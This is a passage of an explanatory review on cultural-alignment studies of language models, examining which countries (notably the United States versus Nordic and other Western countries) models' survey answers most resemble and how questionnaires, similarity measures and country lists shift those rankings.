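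This matters for the Anthropic test because the model's answers were often far more concentrated on one option than any population's. On a question about sex between unmarried adults, the model assigned a probability of 0.8 percent to "morally unacceptable", the answer chosen by about 31 percent of both Americans and Russians. It assigned 67.3 percent to the answer that it depends on the situation.

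### What the 2023 test found

Durmus and colleagues report that the model's default answers were most similar to those of the United States, Canada, Australia and some European and South American countries. This supports placing the United States among the closest countries. However, they present the scores as colours on a world map, without a table of countries, and don't give the United States' rank against Canada, Australia, Britain, Germany or Sweden, or the size of the gaps. They list the United States first among their examples, which is weak evidence that it had the highest score.

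The team shuffled the options and reached largely the same conclusions. When they asked the questions in Russian, the answers were still closer to those of the United States, Canada and some European countries than to Russia's.

The model was an early Anthropic assistant that the company has since replaced many times. It might be expected to give American answers, because most of its training text was in English and the human feedback came mainly from North Americans whose demographics roughly matched the American census. But its written principles encouraged it to consider perspectives from outside the United States, and the amount of training on human feedback had no strong effect on whose opinions it resembled.

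The questions also cover different subjects from those on the map. When the researchers had the model sort the questions by topic, most fell under "Politics and policy" and "Regions and countries". One question is whether the economic problems of Greece and Italy threaten the respondent's own country, and another is whether the American government respects the personal freedoms of its people. A model could answer such questions from an American point of view and still be closer to Swedes on religion or abortion. Part of the disagreement between GlobalOpinionQA and the map may therefore come from the choice of questions rather than the choice between means and distributions.

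### Countries answered different questions

Each country's average covers only the questions its people answered, so two countries' scores can rest on very different sets of questions. Durmus and colleagues don't report how many questions each country answered. Pew surveys the United States often and some Nordic countries rarely. The seventh wave of the World Values Survey includes no Nordic country outside its European partner study, so the Nordic scores should rest on Pew's questions alone.

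A made-up example shows how this could change the ranking:

| | Similarity on foreign affairs | Similarity on family and religion | Questions answered | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 0.60 | 0.80 | Both topics equally | 0.70 |
| Norway | 0.62 | 0.82 | Foreign affairs only | 0.62 |

The model is closer to Norwegians on both topics, yet the United States gets the higher score because Norwegians never answered the easier questions. The same error could equally favor a Nordic country if it had answered mostly questions on which the model matches everyone. Comparing two countries only on the questions that both answered would avoid this error, and anyone can do so because Anthropic has published the dataset.

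*Speak vs. Know* (Liu, Kaneko and Chu, 2026) later used the same dataset, with 26 countries and the 100 questions on which countries disagree most. Coverage was patchy. Each country had answered only a small part of the 100 questions, and a few had answered fewer than five. The models included GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which are much newer than the model in the original test. But on this dataset the researchers always told the models which country to imitate, so the results don't show where the United States would rank based on the models' default answers.

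*Unintended Impacts of LLM Alignment on Global Representation* (2024) tests the default answers of nine openly available models before and after preference tuning, the part of post-training that uses people's choices between responses. All nine were closer to Nigeria than to the United States before tuning, and the order reversed afterward. The comparison covers only the countries with the most responses in each of seven world regions, which reduces the coverage problem. However, the change relative to Nigeria is little evidence of whether the models are closer to the United States than to Canada or Sweden.

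This study also describes its measure as 1 minus the Jensen-Shannon divergence, whereas the original used the distance, which is the square root of the divergence. The two measures can rank countries differently because squaring the distances gives large mismatches more weight. Suppose a model's distances on two questions are 0.30 and 0.30 for one country and 0.10 and 0.45 for another. The second country is closer by average distance (0.275 against 0.30), but the first is closer by average divergence (0.09 against 0.106).

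### Asking models to state percentages

In *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion* (AAAI 2026), Liu, Kaneko and Chu compared eight models with 66 countries and territories from the seventh wave of the World Values Survey. They started with 259 questions and dropped those that require a nationality, personal experience or wording specific to one country, which left 144. Because the countries answered nearly the same questionnaire, differences in coverage matter much less here than in GlobalOpinionQA.

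The researchers considered token probabilities too concentrated to represent opinion. They instead asked each model to write out a percentage for every option. Their score uses the Wasserstein distance, which measures how much of one distribution would have to move, and how many steps along the answer scale, to turn it into the other. For a question with k options,

score = 1 − Wasserstein distance ÷ (k − 1).

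Unlike Jensen-Shannon similarity, this score accounts for the order of the options. In the three-point example above, country A would get 0.50 and country B 0.85.

For DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, the United States ranked first with 0.8972, followed by Chile with 0.8948, and then Slovakia, Mongolia, Northern Ireland and Canada. The lead over Chile is 0.0024. The appendix to the preprint, *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion* (2025), gives Chile a score of 0.8937 instead, a difference nearly half as large as the lead. It also reports that all the models scored high with the United States, Chile, Thailand, Canada, Mongolia and Slovakia.

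Some of the lower scores are surprising too. The table shows seven countries for which the researchers print exact figures:

| Country | GPT-4 | GPT-5 | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chile | 0.8830 | 0.9051 | 0.8937 |
| Argentina | 0.8694 | 0.8943 | 0.8766 |
| Russia | 0.8640 | 0.8862 | 0.8780 |
| Brazil | 0.8606 | 0.8834 | 0.8655 |
| Germany | 0.8468 | 0.8826 | 0.8543 |
| Japan | 0.8441 | 0.8744 | 0.8541 |
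| China | 0.8152 | 0.8348 | 0.8174 |

All eight models are closer to Chile than to Germany, and seven are closer to Russia than to Germany. This is hard to reconcile with the map, where OpenAI's models are beside Protestant Europe.

One possible explanation is the wording of the prompt, which tells the model to give percentages "based on your understanding of how humans may respond". The prompt names no country, so the replies count as default answers, but the model is estimating what people in general think. A good estimate would resemble the world average, and countries with opinions close to that average would score high regardless of the model's own leanings.

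Liu and colleagues calculated how similar the world average distribution of human answers is to each country's, then compared the result with each model's similarity to that country. For DeepSeek-R1, GPT-4 and Qwen2.5, the two figures for the United States differ by less than 0.02, so a model that reported the world average would have matched Americans about as well as these three did. GPT-5's figure differs by more than 0.02, so closeness to the world average may not explain every model's similarity to the United States equally well. DeepSeek-R1 is less similar to Chile, Slovakia and Mongolia than the world average is, and more similar to some developed countries.

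The United States' first-place ranking is therefore weak evidence that DeepSeek-R1 answers like an American. The researchers suggest that the model captures an average view across countries.

They also tested whether changing the prompt, such as by reordering the options or giving fewer examples, affected the scores. The new country scores correlated with the old ones at between 0.966 and 0.998. This suggests that the broad ordering, with Egypt and Myanmar at the bottom, is stable, but even with a correlation of 0.99 across 66 countries, first place could easily change when the top two are 0.0024 apart. Changing the measure could affect the ranking more, since the Wasserstein-based score correlates with a score based on Jensen-Shannon divergence at only 0.86 to 0.93.

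The biggest limit on this result is the list of countries, since the United States could be compared only with those that took part. Sweden, Norway, Denmark, Finland, Iceland and Switzerland are missing, which leaves Germany and the Netherlands to represent Protestant Europe. Ireland is missing as well.

### Why Mongolia came second

Mongolia's high rank led the same researchers, Liu and colleagues, to look more closely at stated percentages in *Speak vs. Know*. Mongolia ranked second of 66 for OLMo-3.1-32B, an open model trained on almost no Mongolian text. Opinion in Mongolia was spread almost evenly over the answer options. Models also tend to spread their stated percentages widely, so the two distributions have a similar shape even if the model has no information about Mongolia.

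The researchers measured this spread on a scale from 0, where one option gets the entire share, to 1, where all options get equal shares. The spread averaged 0.77 for human answers, between 0.83 and 0.87 for the percentages that three open models wrote out, and between 0.17 and 0.51 for the same models' next-token probabilities. Comparisons using the written percentages therefore favour countries where opinion is divided, while those using token probabilities favour countries where people agree. The same model's nearest country can change depending on which measure a researcher uses.

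For these three models, the option with the highest stated percentage was also the one with the highest token probability on only 56 to 68 percent of questions. Token probabilities are the better guide to default behaviour because they determine what a user sees, even though the stated percentages resemble a real population's answers more closely.

The American result is more convincing than the Mongolian one. Answers spread equally across all options would score 0.863 with Mongolia and 0.800 with the United States. OLMo scored 0.888 and 0.892, an improvement of only 0.025 for Mongolia but 0.092 for the United States. Evenly spread answers therefore can't explain why the United States ranks high.

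To bring the percentages closer to actual behaviour, the researchers mixed them with the token probabilities and ranked the 66 countries again. Averaged over six models, these were the changes in rank for some of the countries that moved most:

| Country | Average rank, stated percentages | Average rank, mixture |
|---|---|---|
| Slovakia | 8.5 | 14.8 |
| Mongolia | 14.0 | 25.3 |
| New Zealand | 17.5 | 7.8 |
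| Germany | 28.2 | 16.0 |
| Netherlands | 36.0 | 20.8 |

According to the paper, the United States and Northern Ireland were the top two for every model. For OLMo, this can be true only of the mixture, because Mongolia came second to the United States when the researchers used stated percentages alone.

Germany, the Netherlands and New Zealand all rise when the ranking gives more weight to what the models would answer. They remain well behind the United States, but the mixture only partly reflects those answers. For GPT-4.1, token probabilities make up less than a quarter of it. A ranking by token probabilities alone might move these countries up further, or it might favour the countries with the most uniform opinions.

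Northern Ireland's place near the top is harder to explain. The preprint *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion* compares countries with one another and finds that Northern Ireland, the Netherlands and New Zealand differ from most other countries but resemble each other. A model close to Northern Ireland would normally be fairly close to the other two. Yet the Netherlands averages 36th place by stated percentages, which suggests that small differences in the shape of the answer distributions have a large effect on rank.

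### Newer models and a European list

Wedgwood, Thaker and colleagues (2026), in *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment*, asked four models 101 questions from the World Values Survey: GPT-5.4, Qwen3-235B, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6. They compared each model's single answers with the answer distributions of 13 groups of respondents, sorted by country and interview language. They wanted to see how far a model moves towards a population when the prompt names that population's country. They don't rank the countries by how close they are to the models' default answers, so the United States has no rank here either.

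When GPT-5.4 had to predict how someone from a given country would answer, its distance from the real answers fell by 0.073 on average. The improvement was only 0.010 for Britain, 0.018 for French-speaking Canadians and 0.025 for the United States. The researchers conclude that the default answers needed less adjustment for these three groups. That fits a default close to the English-speaking cluster, but small improvements can also come from poor predictions. Qwen3's answers moved 0.012 further from those of Americans when it was asked to predict them, much as GPT-4o stopped matching Finland when Tao and colleagues told it to answer as a Finn. None of the 13 groups comes from Protestant Europe.

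*People Are Not Just Their Countries* (2026) has the opposite gap, because it uses the European Social Survey, which leaves out the United States. Across the models it tested, Sweden had the best match and Bulgaria the worst, with scores 0.0896 apart, and the Scandinavian and central European countries generally matched well. Answering style may account for part of the pattern, since Claude Opus 4.7 and Mistral's large model tended to choose the middle of the scale. A model that does this will match populations that avoid extreme answers, whatever those populations believe.

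Sweden comes first in one comparison and the United States in others, but none of these includes both countries. The scores come from different questionnaires and models, so they can't be combined to rank the two countries. A direct test would have to compare models with both populations on the same questions and read the models' answers in the same way.

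## What changes with longer questionnaires and other lists of countries?

The Inglehart-Welzel map uses ten questions, a small part of the World Values Survey. When researchers compare models with countries on dozens or hundreds of questions, the United States ranks anywhere from first to fourteenth in similarity to the models. The ranking varies partly because the studies use different questions and models, and partly because they compare different countries. In several studies, the United States was the only English-speaking country included.

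### 262 variables and a place beside the United States

Atari, Xue and colleagues (2023), in *Which Humans?*, treated a GPT model from OpenAI as one more country in the survey's seventh wave, alongside 94,278 people in 65 countries. They put each question to the model 1,000 times, to get about as many answers as in a national sample. After cleaning the data, they put the remaining 262 variables on a common scale and ran a hierarchical cluster analysis, which builds a tree by repeatedly joining the two most similar countries or groups of countries.

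GPT was closest to the United States and Uruguay, followed by a group made up of Canada, Northern Ireland, New Zealand, Britain, Australia, Andorra, Germany and the Netherlands. This is better evidence for an American default than most, because the comparison included five other English-speaking populations. However, it included no Nordic countries, since none took part in the survey's own seventh wave.

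The country a model joins in a tree can also differ from the country nearest to it. Suppose a model sits at 0 on a line, country A at −1.1, country B at 1.0 and country C at 1.6. B and C are only 0.6 apart, so they join first. In a common version of the method, the model's distance to that pair is the average of 1.0 and 1.6, which is 1.3. Country A is 1.1 away, so the model joins A, although B is the nearest country. Canada or Britain could likewise be closer to GPT than the United States is, yet sit on a different branch.

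*AI may sound human...but whose values does it reflect?* (MacAndrew, 2026), an interview with Atari, gives a different list of the statistically closest countries for the same research: Germany, Britain, Australia and New Zealand, but not the United States. The difference between branches and distances could explain this, as could a later version of the analysis. MacAndrew adds that the results changed little with newer models or when the questions were translated into Spanish, which supports the Western placement but not any particular neighbour.

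GPT's answers correlate less with those of countries that are culturally further from the United States (r = −.70 over 49 countries). Similarity to GPT correlates even more strongly with the UN's Human Development Index (r = .85), so it may reflect wealth and education as much as cultural closeness to the United States.

Atari and colleagues included Nordic countries in a smaller test of thinking style. The task is to pick which two of three things belong together, such as shampoo, hair and beard. People who think in abstract categories pair hair with beard, while people who think in terms of use pair hair with shampoo. Among 31 human populations, GPT's answers were closest to those of the Netherlands, Finland, Sweden and Ireland. The task doesn't measure values, and nearly all of the human data came from visitors to a research website. Still, the result shows that adding northern European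 countries to the comparison can change which ones are closest to the model.

### Claude against 89 countries

*Does Claude's Constitution Have a Culture?* (Pourdavood, 2026) has the most detailed ranking that includes both the United States and the Nordic countries. Its questions come from GlobalOpinionQA, whose World Values Survey portion has answers from up to 90 countries, including Sweden, Norway, Denmark and Iceland. The answers for those four presumably come from the European Values Study. If so, Anthropic's 2023 comparison could have drawn on more than Pew's surveys for them, although the list of countries in the World Values Survey's seventh wave suggests otherwise.

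From that portion, Pourdavood chose 55 items on which country averages differ most. Ten each concern moral questions, religion, political authority and the economy, eight concern tolerance, and seven concern gender and the family. The choice makes sense, because a question that every country answers alike can't place a model. But a question whose answers vary widely across 90 countries may vary little within the West. For example, Swedes and Americans can give similar answers to a question that Egyptians answer very differently.

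Claude Sonnet 4, a 2025 model from Anthropic, was told to choose the option that best represented its view and answered each question five times. Of the 275 replies, 233 were usable, and 52 questions got at least one usable answer. Even at a temperature of 1.0, Claude gave the same answer all five times on 40 of the 47 questions with more than one valid run.

Pourdavood then correlated Claude's answers with each country's average answers:

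| Rank among 89 countries | Country | Correlation with Claude |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Germany | 0.861 |
| 2 | Netherlands | 0.846 |
| 3 | New Zealand | 0.844 |
| 4 | Great Britain | 0.816 |
| 5 | Northern Ireland | 0.801 |
| 6 | Sweden | 0.800 |
| 14 | United States | 0.769 |
| 89 | Libya | 0.284 |

The first six countries are split evenly between Protestant Europe and the English-speaking cluster, so the result doesn't favour either group. It separates the United States from the other English-speaking countries, although the confidence intervals for Germany and the United States overlap.

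The number of questions with data varies between countries here too. It ranges from 39 to 55 among the eleven countries for which Pourdavood reports it, including Sweden and the United States. A country that took part only in the European study would plausibly have data for close to 39 questions, so Sweden's correlation may be based on fewer questions than the American one.

Other measures rank the closest countries differently, but the United States is still not among them. Pourdavood also placed Claude on the map's two axes, using only the questions from the 55 that belong to each axis. The nearest countries, with their distances from Claude, were Denmark (0.354), the Netherlands (0.452), Norway (0.530), Iceland (0.563) and Germany (0.585). Denmark was not among the top six by correlation. A projection that compresses all the questions into two dimensions put Claude nearest to New Zealand,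 the Netherlands, Britain, Canada and Germany.

A ranking by Jensen-Shannon divergence correlated at 0.939 with the first ranking. With about 90 countries, a typical country could still move by around nine places between the two, so the United States could be near the top of the second ranking or well below 14th.

Pourdavood repeated the survey with Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model. Its answers correlated at 0.956 with Sonnet's and differed by 0.41 scale points on average, and the same northern European and English-speaking countries ranked highest. The result therefore holds for two Claude models, but the comparison doesn't include other companies' models.

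### Refusals, advice and out-of-range answers

Claude tended to refuse questions on religious belief, such as whether God, heaven and hell exist. Americans differ strongly from northern Europeans on religion, so the missing answers could move the United States up or down the ranking.

Without the instruction to state a view, Claude's refusals rose from 14.9 to 44.4 percent of replies, and it refused 22 of the 55 questions every time. On the 33 questions it answered under both conditions, its positions moved by only 0.21 scale points on average. The instruction seems to have made Claude more willing to answer, without much changing its answers to the questions that can be compared.

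Pourdavood also rewrote each question as a request for advice, for example from a father whose son has just told him he is gay. Some versions opened with "I'm writing to you from" and one of twelve countries. Another copy of Claude rated the position each reply took, and a human coder agreed closely with its ratings on a sample of 40. Naming a country shifted the advice by about 0.11 standard deviations on average, and no single country's shift was statistically significant. Claude gave much the same advice to users in the United States, Sweden and Egypt. Pourdavood did not rank countries by their similarity to the advice, so the test shows that Claude has a stable default but not whose values that default most resembles.

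Claude repeated a single answer on 47 questions, and on 31 of them (66 percent) that answer fell outside the range of country averages. It rated homosexuality 10 out of 10 on how justifiable it is, while the most accepting country averaged 9.02. Comparing a single repeated answer with a national average makes such results likely, and Pourdavood concedes that the ends of the scales may inflate the count.

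But that explanation doesn't cover every case. On a ten-point question about income equality, Claude answered 2, which isn't at the end of the scale, while country averages ranged from 4.37 to 9.37.

### What a correlation leaves out

A correlation across questions can be high even when a model is far from a country on every one of them. It asks whether the two give high answers to the same questions and low answers to the same questions. It ignores how far apart the answers are, as this made-up example with three ten-point questions shows:

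| | Question 1 | Question 2 | Question 3 | Average gap from model | Correlation with model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model | 10 | 1 | 10 | 0 | 1 |
| Country A | 7 | 4 | 7 | 3.00 | 1.00 |
| Country B | 9 | 3 | 8 | 1.67 | 0.99 |

Country B is closer to the model on every question, but country A has the higher correlation because A's answers follow the model's pattern exactly, in a milder form. Similarly, Claude's answers can correlate at 0.861 with Germany's and still fall outside the human range on most questions. Germany has the most similar pattern of answers, but Germans don't necessarily hold views as strong as Claude's.

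Differences in scale length cause another problem. Some of the 55 questions have two options and others have ten or eleven, so almost anyone will give higher numbers on the long scales than on the short ones. Suppose a model answers 9 and 7 on two ten-point questions where a country averages 7 and 9, and answers 1 and 2 on a pair of two-point questions where the country averages 2 and 1. In each pair, the model gives its higher answer to the question where the country's average is lower. The raw numbers still have a correlation of 0.89, but it falls to −0.74 if we rescale every question to run from 0 to 1.

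Pourdavood standardised the answers for the tree of countries and the map axes, but doesn't mention doing so for the correlations. The published correlations can't come from answers standardised across countries, because standardising would give each question an average of zero over all countries. Claude's covariances with the countries would then add up to zero, apart from small effects of missing data, so some correlations would have to be negative. All 89 are positive, and the lowest is 0.284.

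The correlations therefore come either from raw answers or from answers rescaled differently. If the answers are raw, scale length raised all the correlations and gave questions with many answer options more weight than the two-option questions about neighbours. The leading countries don't depend on this, because the tree used standardised answers and also grouped Claude with Germany, the Netherlands and New Zealand. There is no such check for the United States' rank of 14th.

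Any score that averages over questions also ignores how each person's answers are related. In a real population, people who accept abortion may also tend to accept divorce, and a model can match the average on both questions without reproducing that link. Libovický (2026), in *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions*, found that high average agreement with human data doesn't guarantee that a model reproduces such links. The paper also found that two common ways of comparing distributions, mean-squared distance and Kullback-Leibler divergence, correlated only weakly, which is another reason the nearest country can depend on the measure.

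### Eleven countries, and thirty without the United States

*LLMs and Cultural Values* (2025) combined 39 World Values Survey questions with 24 from a questionnaire by the Dutch researcher Geert Hofstede. Ten models answered them in eleven languages, sometimes with an instruction to reply as a person from a given country. Whatever the language or instruction, their answers still leaned towards the values of the Netherlands, Germany, the United States and Japan.

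The eleven candidates were those four plus Brazil, China, Egypt, India, Iran, Russia and Turkey. (For the Hofstede questions, Egypt was part of a combined group of Arab countries.) The list had no other English-speaking country besides the United States and no Nordic country, but Germany and the Netherlands represented Protestant Europe. The United States shared the lead with these two and was not clearly ahead of them.

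The models' similarity to Japan is harder to explain by Western values. They gave fairly neutral answers on most topics, though they took progressive positions on some, such as social tolerance. The neutral answers may have brought them closer to Japan if Japan's averages lie near the middle of the scales.

*People Are Not Just Their Countries*, the study in which Sweden matched best and Bulgaria worst, tested ten models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Mistral and DeepSeek on 47 questions from the European Social Survey of 2023-2024. The good match for Scandinavia thus doesn't depend on the World Values Survey's questions. The models are also less likely to have memorised the European Social Survey's results, because it has featured less in tests of language models than the World Values Survey.

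Its score also avoids comparing a model with a national average. For each of 50,116 respondents and each question,

score = 1 − |person's answer − model's answer| ÷ number of options.

The researchers took the model's most frequent answer across 20 runs, then averaged the scores over questions and over the people in a country. Sweden's lead over Bulgaria is about 0.45 of a step on a question with five options. This is larger than the gap between any two groups the researchers defined by education, income, religion or another personal characteristic.

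The models matched educated and well-off people better everywhere, so the researchers tested whether education and income explained Sweden's place. They reweighted each country's sample to have roughly the same social make-up as the whole survey, and the differences between countries hardly shrank. For GPT-5.5, the standard deviation of the country scores fell from 0.0249 to 0.0241. Something other than the social make-up recorded in the survey therefore brings Swedes close to the models.

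The choice of questions mattered more. In a subset of 21 items, each item describes an imaginary person's general values and asks how similar the respondent is to that person. On those items, a respondent's country explained much less of how closely their answers matched those of the GPT, DeepSeek and Mistral Medium models than it did on the full list. Sweden and Bulgaria may therefore differ more in practical opinions than in abstract values. With a questionnaire about general principles alone, the nearest country could easily be less distinct.

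Sweden ranked first among 29 European countries and Israel, which is good evidence that the models resemble Swedes more than they resemble most other Europeans. The list didn't include the United States, so the ranking can't show whether the models are closer to Swedes or Americans.

### Questions about jobs and bosses

The results that most clearly place language models closest to the United States come from the Hofstede questionnaire. Hofstede developed it from a survey of employees at a large international company, and much of it concerns work. For example, respondents say how important job security is in an ideal job and whether subordinates are afraid to contradict their boss. The 24 questions yield six scores, for power distance (how far people accept unequal power), individualism, masculinity (preferring competition and achievement to cooperation), uncertainty avoidance, long-term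 orientation and indulgence.

Luther and Brown (2025), in *The American Ghost in the Machine*, gave the questionnaire to eight models 50 times each, with the instruction "You are an average person answering a survey question." They compared the models with China, France, India, Iran, Japan and the United States, and measured the distance to each country by adding up the absolute differences on the six scores.

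The United States was nearest to five of the eight models. The table's last two columns show how far each model's default answers are from those it gave as an average person from the United States or France. These distances are calculated in the same way, using the scores that Luther and Brown publish.

| Model | Nearest candidate | Distance to the United States | Default to the model's "American" answers | Default to the model's "French" answers |
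|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | United States | 52.13 | 73.0 | 96.2 |
| GPT-5 | United States | 87.13 | 28.3 | 113.8 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | United States | 97.91 | 71.5 | 45.5 |
| GPT-4.1 | United States | 107.79 | 56.7 | 77.6 |
| Claude Opus 4 | United States | 114.19 | 28.2 | 58.6 |
| Llama 3.1 | Iran (67.6) | 181.29 | 60.0 | 127.0 |
| Mistral Large | Japan (179.27) | 192.13 | 79.5 | 60.4 |
| GPT-4 | Iran (88.5) | 195.19 | 90.6 | 155.5 |

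Telling GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4 to answer as an American changed the six scores by less than five points each on average. This suggests that the two models have an American default, at least on questions about work and everyday life. But Luther and Brown didn't ask any model to answer as a Briton or a Swede, and those answers might have been just as close to the default.

DeepSeek-V3.1 behaved differently. Its default answers were the closest of all to those of real Americans, but when it was told to answer as an American, its answers were 98.31 away from theirs. GPT-4o similarly lost its match with Finland.

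The questionnaire also produces some odd matches. GPT-4 is closest to Iran here, but it was closest to Australia on Tao and colleagues' map. Llama's match with Iran is closer than GPT-5's match with the United States. These matches don't show that GPT-4 or Llama has Iranian views on religion or homosexuality, since the questionnaire has no questions about either.

Small differences in answers can produce such results because the formulas multiply them. For power distance,

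score = 35 × (m07 − m02) + 25 × (m20 − m23) + C,

where m07 is the average answer to question 7, and so on, and C is a constant. Question 7 asks how important it is that the boss consults you. If a model answers one step higher on its five-point scale, its score rises by 35, which is 40 percent of GPT-5's entire distance to the United States. Luther and Brown report that a question or two account for most of the variation in each score.

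The constants make the distances to real countries even less certain. Hofstede's published country scores include constants that he doesn't report, so *LLMs and Cultural Values* concludes that absolute scores can't be compared. Luther and Brown chose their own constants to centre the models' results on 50. Suppose a model scores 50 on one dimension, the United States 62 and another country 30. The model is 12 points from the United States and 20 from the other country. If the constant were 10 lower, the model would score 40, putting it 22 points from the United States and 10 from the other country.

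GPT-5's masculinity score, for example, is 67.85, exactly the constant for that dimension, so the model's answers to the four questions cancelled out. How American GPT-5 looks on masculinity therefore depends entirely on the constant the researchers chose. Comparing a model's default answers with its "American" answers avoids this problem, because both scores include the same constant and it doesn't affect the difference between them.

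*DeepSeek's WEIRD Behavior* (Luther and Brown, 2025), by the same researchers, compared six models with only the United States and China. When the prompt was in English and named no country, five models were closer to the United States. GPT-4 was closer to China, at a distance of 127.75, compared with 191.75 from the United States. DeepSeek-V3's distance from the United States was 97.91 in the six-country study, which used 50 surveys per model, and 68.5 in this one, which used 20.

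### How the list of countries affects the winner

Comparing a model with only two countries can't show that the United States is the closest country overall. A model that answered exactly as the average Briton does could still count as American if the only alternative were China. Luther and Brown acknowledge this and suggest that Britain, Australia or Singapore might be closer. The table shows which alternatives to the United States each study included.

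| Study | Items | Candidate countries | Measure | Nearest country | Rank of the United States |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atari and colleagues | 262 variables | 65; no Nordic country | Cluster tree | United States and Uruguay | Joint first |
| Pourdavood, all questions | 52 of 55 answered | 89; Nordic and English-speaking countries included | Correlation | Germany | 14th |
| Pourdavood, map axes | The relevant items among the 55 | 90 | Straight-line distance | Denmark | 6th or lower |
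| *LLMs and Cultural Values* | 63 | 11; no Nordic country, no other English-speaking country | Similarity to survey answers | Netherlands, Germany, United States and Japan, as a group | Among the top four |
| *People Are Not Just Their Countries* | 47 | 29 European countries and Israel | Average closeness to individuals | Sweden | Not a candidate |
| Luther and Brown, eight models | 24 | 6; no Nordic country, no other English-speaking country | Sum of differences on six scores | United States for five models | First for five of eight |
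| Luther and Brown, six models | 24 | 2: United States and China | Sum of differences on six scores | United States for five models | First for five of six |

The United States ranks highest in the studies with the fewest competing countries, but these studies also differ in questions, models and measures. We can use Pourdavood's ranking to test the effect of the country list separately. We keep Claude's answers and correlations unchanged, remove every country that another study left out, and see where the United States would then rank.

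| List applied to Claude's ranking | Countries known to stay ahead of the United States | Best possible rank of the United States |
|---|---|---|
| Pourdavood's 89 countries | Thirteen, including Germany, New Zealand and Sweden | 14th |
| Atari and colleagues' 65 countries | Germany, Netherlands, New Zealand, Britain, Northern Ireland | 6th |
| The 11 countries of *LLMs and Cultural Values* | Germany, Netherlands | 3rd |
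| Luther and Brown's six countries | None | 1st |

The ranks in the last column are the best possible because Pourdavood names only six of the thirteen countries ahead of the United States. France, for example, could be among the other seven. Even so, the same set of answers can put the United States 14th or possibly first, depending on which countries are listed. The list of eleven would leave Germany and the Netherlands ahead of the United States, which fits the group of countries that *LLMs and Cultural Values* found.

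*Which Humans?* places GPT beside the United States, and the Nordic countries missing from its list are not enough to explain this. Claude would still be closer to five other countries on that list than to the United States. Other possible causes are a real difference between an early GPT model and Claude, the much longer questionnaire, and the use of a tree instead of a ranking.

The Hofstede comparisons could easily be extended to more countries, because scores for more than 100 countries and regions are public and Luther and Brown publish the models' scores. A country would replace the United States as GPT-5's nearest neighbour if its six scores differed from the model's by a total of less than 87.13. That result would also be provisional, because the constants are unsettled.

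## On which questions do models part from the average American?

A ranking over dozens of questions combines some that Americans and northern Europeans answer differently with others that they answer alike. Looking at individual questions shows where a model differs from the average American. On a few, models may be closer to Americans than to Swedes or Germans.

How much a question matters for this comparison depends on two things. Let m be the model's answer, u the American average and s the Swedish average. Measured in squared distance, the question favours Sweden over the United States by

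(m − u)² − (m − s)² = (s − u) × (2m − u − s).

The first factor is the gap between the two countries, and the second is twice the model's distance from their midpoint. Suppose Swedes average 9 on a ten-point question, Americans average 6, and the model answers 10. The result is 3 × 5 = 15 in Sweden's favour. If Swedes average 9, Americans average 8.8, and the model answers 1, the result is 0.2 × (−15.8) = −3.2, which slightly favours the United States, although the model is about eight points from both countries. An answer far from both countries' averages can therefore have very little effect on which one the model is closer to overall.

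### Claude's answers, question by question

Pourdavood's survey of Claude Sonnet 4 lists Claude's answers to individual questions next to the range of country averages. The last column below gives the gap between Claude and the closest country as a share of the scale's length. Claude is therefore at least that far from the average American and the average Swede.

| Question and scale | Claude | Country averages | Gap to the closest country |
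|---|---|---|---|
| Parents beating children justifiable (1–10) | 1 | 1.23 to 6.01 | 3% |
| Women's equal rights (1–11) | 11 | 6.08 to 10.74 | 3% |
| Death penalty justifiable (1–10) | 1 | 1.67 to 7.18 | 7% |
| Men make better leaders (1–4) | 4 | 1.73 to 3.69 | 10% |
| Homosexuality justifiable (1–10) | 10 | 1.12 to 9.02 | 11% |
| Sex before marriage justifiable (1–10) | 10 | 1.12 to 8.83 | 13% |
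| Homosexual couples as parents (1–5) | 1 | 1.75 to 4.63 | 19% |
| Army takeover (1–11) | 1 | 2.87 to 8.58 | 19% |
| Income equality (1–10) | 2 | 4.37 to 9.37 | 26% |
| Drug addicts as neighbours (1–2) | 2 | 1.01 to 1.64 | 36% |

In every row, Claude's answer lies beyond all the country averages, so the closest country is the one with the most extreme average in that direction. The United States could be closest only if its average were the most extreme.

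The average American probably doesn't share Claude's view of homosexuality. The question belongs to the self-expression axis, where Americans have scored below Swedes, the Dutch and Australians. GPT-4o and two other models gave the same answer as Claude in Nguyen and Ahmad's test. Claude and Americans probably differ on the death penalty too. The United States still executes people and the countries of western Europe do not, so Americans are probably further than western Europeans from answering "never justifiable".

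The questions about income and drug addicts are less useful. In the survey's usual wording of the income question, a low number means incomes should be more equal, and a high number means individual effort needs larger incentives. If the item kept that order, Claude is more egalitarian than any population in the data, including Swedes. This answer doesn't support the guess that a product of an American company would favour incentives. But it doesn't place Claude close to Sweden either, because every country is at least a quarter of the scale away.

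Homosexuality is the only one of the map's ten questions in this table. Claude's answer on abortion can't be inferred from Pourdavood's claim that it chose the most permissive option, 10, on every moral question except those about harm. The paper's figures contradict that claim, because Claude averaged about 8 on divorce and answered 5 on both casual sex and prostitution. The raw replies are public, so readers can look up the abortion answer and compare it with national averages.

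The softer answers also vary more than Claude's answer on homosexuality, which never changed. Claude gave divorce a 10 twice and a 7 three times. Without the instruction to state a view, its answer on prostitution rose from 5 to 7, and the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 gave casual sex a 7 while Sonnet gave it a 5. On questions where Western averages are close together, a two-point shift could change which country is nearest.

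### Religion, authority and abortion

Pourdavood's scores on two axes show which group of questions most separates Claude from the United States. On the self-expression axis, Claude scores 1.881, almost the same as Denmark's 1.869 and well above Germany's 1.298. On the secular axis, Claude scores 0.438, close to Germany's 0.405 and well above Denmark's 0.085 and the Netherlands' 0.001.

Claude is therefore more secular than the Danes and the Dutch, who were more secular than Americans in Inglehart and Welzel's data. If Americans are still less secular than both, Claude differs more from Americans than from any of these Europeans on the secular questions. Refusals leave some doubt about the secular score, but only three of the 55 questions got no usable answer in the main survey. The additional refusals on God, heaven and hell came when Pourdavood removed the instruction to state a view.

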